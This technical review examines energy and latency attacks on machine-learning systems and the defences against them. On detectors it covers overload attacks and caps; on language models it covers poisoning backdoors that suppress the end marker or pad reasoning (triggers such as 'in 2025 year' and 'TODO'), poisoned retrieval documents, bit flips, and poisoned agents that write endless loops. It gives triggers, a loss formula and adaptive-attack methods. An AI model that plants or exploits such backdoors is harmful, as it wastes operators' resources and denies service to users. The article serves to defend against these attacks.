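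The researchers optimised the attack against the undefended pipeline and did not test an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could not force more than 564 comparisons per frame in the main set-up, but could target re-identification or another stage outside the caps. The caps may also make it easier to blind the tracker, because when the first stage accepts only 20 boxes, an attacker needs only 20 false boxes that score higher than the real ones to crowd them out.

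### Training the detector to resist

Wang and colleagues object to fixed limits on the number of objects because a limit high enough for a crowd lets many false detections through, while a lower one rejects real people. They instead used adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it. Their method, Underload, alters images so that the detector is more likely to detect objects that aren't there, then trains it to give the right answer on those images. It concentrates on the background, where attacks create false objects most easily.

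The training target depends on the hardware. If n boxes enter suppression, the deadline is T and the network itself takes T₀, then the system meets its deadline when

$$\alpha\frac{n^2}{S}+\beta\frac{n}{B}\le T-T_0$$

Here S is the speed at which the processor compares boxes, B is the bandwidth between the two processors, and α and β are scaling factors. The largest acceptable number of boxes is then

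$$n_{\max}=\frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2}+\frac{4\alpha}{S}(T-T_0)}-\frac{\beta}{B}\right)$$

The published solution differs from this one and implies that more spare time would allow fewer boxes, which must be a mistake.

On a Jetson Orin NX under attack, Underload raised the speed from 13 to 43 frames per second. It also restored much of the accuracy, although the loss on clean images varied widely. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of a small YOLOv5 detector under the Overload attack.

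| Images | Clean, standard → Underload | Attacked, standard → Underload |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (PASCAL VOC) | 73.3 → 68.9 | 4.5 → 53.3 |
| Driving scenes (BDD) | 50.7 → 34.6 | 4.7 → 26.5 |

A loss of 16 points on clean driving scenes is a serious drawback, since most cars will never encounter the attack. Underload also aims to keep the average number of boxes below n_max, so a single image can still exceed it. A developer could instead use n_max as an admission cap on every image. Combining the cap with Underload might work better than either alone, because a hardened detector should leave fewer false boxes to displace real ones under the cap.

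### Cleaning the input

Another approach removes the attacker's changes before the image reaches the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include a faint adversarial pattern. Purification uses another model to reconstruct a clean image, which takes extra time and energy on every input. Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) report that their defence reduced suppression time under an enhanced version of the Phantom Sponges attack by up to 90.18 per cent. According to Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, this defence changes the image's height at random, which probably disrupts a pattern designed for fixed pixel positions.

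Such defences may fail once the attacker accounts for them. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve preprocessing methods on an image classifier split between a device and the cloud. A small model on the device answers when its most likely class is much more likely than the second, and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. Without preprocessing, the attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent.

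The researchers then adapted the attack to each preprocessing method. If the method was random, they optimised the image against the average of many random versions. If it had a step with no useful gradient, they substituted a smooth approximation of it when calculating how to change the image. The adaptive attacks defeated all twelve methods, succeeding on 998 of 1,000 images even in their least successful run. The test involved a classifier and an attacker with full knowledge of the model on the device, so it does not prove the same methods would fail on a detector, but it is a good reason to distrust results from attacks that ignore the defence.

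*GateDrain* instead proposes limiting requests to the cloud. Each user can send an initial burst of 5 images and then 0.69 per second. An attacker with 250 accounts could still send about 11,600 images in a minute, so the researchers added a shared limit for all users who have not logged in, with a burst of 20 followed by 14.95 per second. This allows at most 917 images in a minute, however many accounts the attacker opens. If an image is rejected, the user gets the answer computed on the device. In a simulated attack, the researchers estimated that adding the shared limit lowered accuracy for legitimate users from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent.

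### Delivery channels and fixed amounts of work

An admission cap works the same way whether the extra boxes come from an altered image, a projector, a backdoor or tampered weights. Suppose a backdoor makes a detector propose 10,000 candidate boxes, which form about 50 million pairs. A cap of 1,000 boxes would reduce that to about 500,000 pairs.

Training-based defences depend more on how the attack is delivered. A contractor who plants a backdoor can skip the adversarial training, and later tampering can undo it. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) describes an attack that changes bits in a detector's memory to slow its suppression step. Gu and colleagues report that changing 31 bits added as much as 71.6 milliseconds of delay.

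The cap needs protection, because an attacker who can edit the software or the stored limit can raise it. Calibrating the cap on clean video can also fail, as it can for an energy alarm, if the detector has already been poisoned to produce many boxes on every image. A developer could avoid this calibration problem by basing the cap on the deadline, as in the formula for n_max.

An admission cap cannot undo sponge poisoning that acts only on activation sparsity, because such an attack adds no multiplications and only reduces how many the hardware can skip. If a layer has a million multiplications per image, a cap of a million changes nothing, and a lower cap would omit calculations that the model may need even when it has not been attacked.

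A designer could instead cap the number of non-zero activations by setting the smallest ones to zero. This would restore some of the energy saving but could make the model less accurate. An attacker could respond by making the unwanted activations larger, so that the cap removes useful ones first.

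## Language models poisoned to keep generating

Operators can cap the energy use of a language model more easily than that of an image classifier, because an attack that prolongs the model's answers adds whole passes through the network, which the operator can count and stop at any point. These attacks can also leave evidence in the training data, so filtering the data may work against them, even though it would find nothing after ordinary sponge poisoning.

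### How a model stops

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one. The answer ends when it picks the end-of-sequence token, or end marker. If the marker had the same probability p at every step, the average answer would be 1/p tokens long, and the chance of an answer running past n tokens would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 1/500 chance of stopping at each token, its average answer has 500 tokens and practically none reaches 16,384. If an attacker lowers that chance to 1/50,000, about 72 per cent of answers run past 16,384 tokens. In a real model, the chance of stopping is tiny in the middle of a sentence and rises sharply when the answer is complete, so the attacker has to suppress that rise.

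Energy use grows at least in proportion to output length, apart from the fixed amount needed to process the prompt. Later tokens take somewhat more energy to generate than early ones because the model has to load stored results for every preceding token.

### One poisoned sample in ten

In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first tested attacks that need no poisoning. They sent seven models 125 requests for very long outputs, such as repeating a word 16,000 times, and the answers averaged roughly 2,000 tokens or fewer. They suspected that a model rarely writes an answer longer than the longest one in its fine-tuning data.

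To test this, they fine-tuned two then-current models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's own service. The training set had nine clean samples and one poisoned sample, which paired a request for repetition with an answer as long as the models could write. This cost less than a dollar. On 100 new requests for repetition, GPT-4o's average output rose from 489 to 16,384 tokens, the maximum. Its quality score on ordinary questions stayed at 9.4 out of 10, and its answers to them did not get longer.

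This is a narrow attack. The test requests were for between 13,386 and 16,833 repetitions, so the user had partly requested a long answer, and a service could refuse such requests. Requests for long articles or source code did not produce longer answers than before. When the poisoned sample was a long article, the output averaged only 1,433 tokens.

The second attack uses a hidden trigger, the phrase "in 2025 year", and assumes that the attacker publishes the finished model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 1 per cent of the samples poisoned. In one version, the poisoned answers were short repetitive strings without an end marker. In another, the answers were normal but lacked the marker, and the attacker also changed the training loss:

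$$L_{\text{text}}+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i$$

L_text is the ordinary loss, K is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the end marker's probability at position i. Training lowers the total loss by making the end marker unlikely at every position. The table gives the average output length in tokens for ordinary questions with the trigger added.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Repetitive samples | Changed loss |
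|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 117 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 153 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B | 125 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

Without the trigger, the models' answers stayed close to their usual length and quality.

Gao and colleagues also poisoned agents, models that run commands or use websites. With the trigger present, a coding agent wrote a program containing an endless loop, and an agent operating a computer issued a command to wait 99,999 seconds, or almost 28 hours. A token limit would not prevent either, because the harmful output is only a few tokens long, so the operator needs a time limit on each command. The wait command uses almost no energy, so it is an attack on availability only.

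### Two claims about this attack

Gu and colleagues summarise their results as 100 per cent success with under 1 per cent poisoning, surviving later safety training. Only some of the experiments combine that success rate with so little poisoning. With 0.1 per cent of samples poisoned and the changed loss, every answer from LLaMA-2-7B still reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. But the GPT-4o attack poisoned 10 per cent of its tiny training set. The 100 per cent success rates come from the agents, with 1 per cent poisoning for coding and 20 per cent for the other two tasks. At 0.1 per cent, the coding attack succeeded on only 22.6 per cent of problems in one of its two test sets.

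The October 2024 version of the paper does not support the second half. Gao and colleagues poisoned models that had already been through safety training, which shows that poisoning can override earlier training. They did not train the models further after poisoning them, and they tested no defences.

### What a reviewer can find in the data

The GPT-4o sample would be easy to catch. Sorting the ten answers by length would put it first, and its repeated text would compress to almost nothing. The fine-tuning service is best placed to run these checks, because the attacker uploads the data to it and later users see only the finished model.

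A length filter would miss the samples with the hidden trigger. The attack reached nearly full strength with repetitive answers of about 5 tokens, so poisoned samples can be shorter than clean ones. A reviewer could instead look for answers that are unrelated to the question or lack an end marker. Some clean samples would also lack the marker, because training programs often cut long texts to a fixed length, which removes it.

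The trainer could also add the end marker to every answer automatically. This should weaken the attack that uses repetitive samples, because that attack depends partly on the marker being missing, but it would not stop an attacker who controls the loss. When Gao and colleagues left the marker in place and changed only the loss, LLaMA-2-7B still produced 14,824 tokens on average.

### Overlong reasoning

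Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an attacker can lengthen it without producing obvious nonsense. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10 to 40 per cent of the fine-tuning data for six such models. Each poisoned sample contained an unusual request to re-examine the reasoning, a long introductory passage with no useful steps, then the original reasoning and answer. Another language model wrote and refined the passage until it read naturally.

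With the trigger present, reasoning became 7 to 18 times longer on a set of competition-style mathematics problems and 30 to 64 times longer on school-level word problems. Poisoning 10 per cent of the samples was enough for a 17-fold increase on one model. Not all the models kept their accuracy, although Liu and colleagues describe the answers as preserved. On the word problems, triggered accuracy fell by 82 per cent for the smallest model and 86 per cent for another, which an operator checking answers would notice, but it did not change for the largest model.

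The poisoned training samples should also be easy to spot. According to the paper, the added passage had to exceed 20,000 or 40,000 words, and the method as described selects the single best passage and reuses it. A search for very long samples or for text shared between samples should find them, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. An attacker could respond by writing a different, shorter passage for each sample.

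In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that comes close to this. Their trigger is the word "TODO", and each repetition of it adds another round of double-checking to the reasoning. The training set had 200 poisoned and 100 clean samples. A language model wrote the extra checks, which were relevant to the problem and led to the right answer.

The effect is much smaller. One or two triggers made the output 2.2 to 5.8 times as long as that of a cleanly fine-tuned model given the same input, and the longest average output was 898 tokens. Accuracy was mostly unchanged or better. The smallest model solved 80 per cent of word problems with two triggers, against 61 per cent for its clean counterpart, so checking the answers would make the backdoor look like an improvement.

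A reviewer who read these samples one at a time might have no reason to reject any of them, because careful double-checking is normal in reasoning data. Checking whether certain phrases occur with longer answers may reveal more. Suppose 100 samples contain the trigger and average 900 tokens, while similar samples average 270 with a standard deviation of 200. The average of 100 samples would typically vary by only about 20 tokens by chance, so a gap of 630 would stand out even in a search over many thousands of phrases. But harmless phrases such as "prove that" also occur with long answers, so the reviewer would have to compare questions of similar difficulty. The search would fail if the trigger were a writing style with no fixed words.

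All of this requires access to the data. Yi and colleagues assume that the attacker distributes a finished model, and in that case there is nothing to review. They tested two defences that a user of the model could apply, and both failed:

- **Asking for brevity:** With an instruction to answer as concisely as possible, the smallest model still went from 139 tokens without the trigger to 386 with two.
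- **Fine-tuning on 100 clean samples:** Reasoning still grew markedly with each trigger. The clean samples presumably did not contain the trigger, so the training had little reason to change the model's response to it.

### Poisoned documents and flipped bits

Some systems search a collection of documents and add the most relevant ones to the prompt. An attacker who can place a text in that collection can lengthen the system's outputs without changing the model. Gu and colleagues describe two such attacks. RA-ICA uses documents that match likely questions and prolong the answers, raising token use by up to 13.1 times while leaving the answers intact. DrainCode targets systems that write software by adding harmless-looking code to the collection. It made outputs 3 to 10 times longer, and 95 to 99 per cent of the programs still passed their tests.

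DrainCode's reported energy increase is only 49 per cent, which is small for such a large increase in output length. Both figures can be right if reading the prompt uses much of the energy. If the output is three times as long, reading the prompt would have to use about three times as much energy as writing a normal answer. The figures might also come from different experiments.

A retrieval filter can inspect these documents, but DrainCode evaded both a trained classifier and a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It might work better to test a document's effect before adding it to the collection. The operator could ask the model a few typical questions with and without the document and compare the lengths of the answers. This appears to be untested, and an attacker might write a document that lengthens answers only to rare questions. The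 operator can also restrict who may add documents, since Gu and colleagues note that the retrieval attack depends on getting a document accepted and ranked highly.

The BitHydra attack suppresses the end marker by flipping 1 to 4 bits in a model's stored weights. It worked on ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. The attack affects every question, so each answer continues until something outside the model stops it. The attacker needs physical access to the machine or a program running on the same hardware.

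A checksum of the model file would miss a bit flipped in memory, because the file on disk stays the same, so the operator would have to check the copy in memory. A dense model with 16 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 32 gigabytes, but nearly all of its weights are read at every generation step anyway. One check per 1,000 steps would add only about 0.1 per cent to the memory traffic, plus the computation of the checksum. No published test of such a check against BitHydra has been found. The operator could also send the model an easy question at intervals and raise an alarm if the answer does not end.

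The table lists which defence could detect each attack. Most of the entries are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Training-data review | Retrieval filter | Weight check | Output monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-stop poisoning | Yes, for repetition or missing end markers | No | No, since fine-tuning changes the weights anyway | Yes, answers reach the limit |
| BadThink | Probably, for very long or shared passages | No | No, for the same reason | Yes by length, less well by style |
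| BadReasoner | Only by linking a phrase to length | No | No, for the same reason | Weakly, since harder questions also give longer answers |
| RA-ICA and DrainCode | No | Sometimes | No | By length, if the increase is large |
| BitHydra | No | No | Yes, in memory | Yes, every answer reaches the limit |

### Detecting long outputs

Output monitoring is the only method in the table that could respond to all five attacks, but it has to distinguish wasteful answers from those that are long because the question is difficult. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation. It distinguished clean from triggered reasoning with 66.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 88.9 per cent for a cruder version of the attack that repeated the same reasoning. These figures match 6/9 and 8/9, so the test set may have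 been small.

BadThink can still be detected by output length, despite the classifier's poor result. In almost every setting, all the triggered outputs were more than twice as long as the clean median. An alarm set at twice the median would catch them, but it would also flag many legitimate answers to hard questions.

Results on *ReasoningBomb*, an attack through prompts, are more discouraging. Gu and colleagues report that its prompts evaded an input detector 99.8 per cent of the time, an output detector 98.7 per cent of the time and the two combined 98.4 per cent of the time. These figures apply to particular detectors and an attack without poisoning, so a better detector might do well against a poisoned model.

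Length alone would not cleanly separate an attack from ordinary use either. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), the strongest version of the attack averaged 19,263 reasoning tokens. Short factual questions took 1,222, but problems from a 2024 mathematics competition took 12,338.

### A hard token limit

A hard token limit is an admission cap on passes through the model. The program counts tokens and stops at a fixed number, whether or not the model has produced an end marker. If a normal answer has n tokens and the limit is L, an attack can multiply the output by at most L/n. For a normal answer of 500 tokens:

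- A limit of 16,000 tokens leaves room for 16,000/500 = 32 times the normal output.
- A limit of 2,000 tokens leaves room for 2,000/500 = 4 times.

Much of the increase reported for attacks that never stop therefore depends on the operator's settings. If only a share f of requests carries a trigger, and the others are normal, total output rises by at most a factor of

$$1+f\left(\frac{L}{n}-1\right)$$

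If 5 per cent of requests are triggered, the average factor is 2.55 under the higher limit and 1.15 under the lower one. BitHydra affects every request, so the full factor of 32 or 4 applies.

The lower limit, 2,000 tokens, would badly damage a service that answers hard questions. Competition problems took over 12,000 reasoning tokens on average, so most would be cut off before the model had written an answer. The operator would pay for 2,000 tokens, the user would get nothing, and a retry would waste as many again. A limit of 16,000 leaves room for the average competition problem but shortens the average ReasoningBomb output by only about 17 per cent or a little more.

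A service with a narrow purpose can set a much lower limit. A shop's assistant that answers questions about deliveries may never need 2,000 tokens, and its operator can measure how many genuine answers a proposed limit would cut short. Where answers vary widely in length, Gu and colleagues recommend adapting the limit to the estimated difficulty of the question. That estimate should not come from the suspect model, because poisoning could inflate it.

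Even a tight limit on answer length doesn't stop every attack. BadReasoner's outputs averaged under 900 tokens, so a limit of 2,000 would hardly affect them, and the attacker could still make a short answer use several times its normal energy. An agent can also call the model repeatedly, staying within the limit each time. Gu and colleagues describe an attack through altered tool descriptions that led agents into chains of more than 60,000 tokens. The operator of an agent therefore needs a limit on the whole task as well as on each answer.

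### Weaker controls on length

Other methods make answers shorter on average without setting a maximum. Gu and colleagues rank them by the guarantee they give:

| Control | Example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Stop after 2,000 tokens | A maximum |
| Statistical stopping rule | Conformal Thinking, which stops when the model is confident enough or further reasoning seems unlikely to help | A bound on risk, if its assumptions hold |
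| Learned length control | CoT-Valve, which adjusts the weights | None; reasoning on word problems fell from 741 to 225 tokens |
| Instruction in the prompt | Concise CoT, which asks for brief reasoning | None; responses became about 48 per cent shorter |

The reported savings were measured in ordinary use. A stopping rule relies on the relation between a model's confidence and its correctness, which a backdoor may change. Training a model to give shorter answers may not shorten its answers to inputs that contain a trigger. Yi and colleagues provide direct evidence against the weakest control, an instruction to be concise, which failed when they tried it.

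### PD3F

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combined monitoring with a gradual limit for each user. After each request, their system records the running time, peak memory, peak processor use, and input and output lengths. It turns these into two indices. One compares the size of the request's resource use with that of past harmless requests:

$$I_c=\frac{\lVert(T,G,L_{\text{out}})\rVert}{\lVert(\bar T,\bar G,\bar L_{\text{out}})\rVert}$$

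T is the running time, G is the peak processor use and L_out is the output length. A bar over a symbol marks its past average. Unless the system rescales these quantities first, output length will usually dominate because its values run into the thousands. The other index measures how closely the pattern of time, memory and lengths resembles that of a normal request.

If both indices are outside their usual ranges, the user's reputation score falls. Users with low scores wait longer, and the system also shortens their answers. For a user with score S, who started at S₀, it begins to encourage an ending after

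$$L_u=L_{\min}+\frac{S}{S_0}(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$$

tokens, where L_min is twice the average output. With an average of 500 tokens and a maximum of 16,000, a user whose score had halved would get 8,500 tokens before the system intervened. It then adjusts the end marker's score according to how repetitive the text is and how far the marker lags behind the likeliest token.

Gu and colleagues list PD3F under hard limits, but Zhang and colleagues' term for L_u, "soft cap", is more accurate because the model can continue past it. Only the system-wide maximum is certain to stop the model. The published formula also multiplies the end marker's score by one of the adjustments. If that score is negative, multiplying it by a number above 1 makes the marker less likely, so the intervention could in principle prolong the output.

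On models poisoned by the method of Gao and colleagues, PD3F identified nearly every attack request on all six models, and about 99 per cent of the requests it flagged were attacks. Three simpler defences also worked against this poisoning: perplexity filtering, a statistical test, and a check of the output by a language model. Changing or rewriting the input did not work, as one would expect when the fault is in the weights.

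Under attack, PD3F usually completed harmless requests at more than four times the rate of a system that served requests in order of arrival. Total processing time fell by about half. Energy use probably fell too, but Zhang and colleagues measured time and throughput, not energy.

Without an attack, the system's effect on processing time varied between models. Llama 70B took 67 per cent longer than when it processed the same requests in order of arrival (7,916 seconds against 4,750), while four of the other five models were faster. Reordering requests alone does not reduce the number of tokens, so the system may have shortened some ordinary answers, or batching and chance may explain the faster times.

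PD3F can judge a request only after it finishes, and a new user starts with a full score. The first attack from each account can therefore run to the system-wide maximum, and an attacker with many accounts could repeat this. If the served model is poisoned, an innocent user may also send a trigger by accident or through a retrieved document and then lose priority. Zhang and colleagues published PD3F before BadThink and BadReasoner appeared and did not test it against either. A backdoor that only doubled the average output length would stay within L_min, below which PD3F never shortens an answer.
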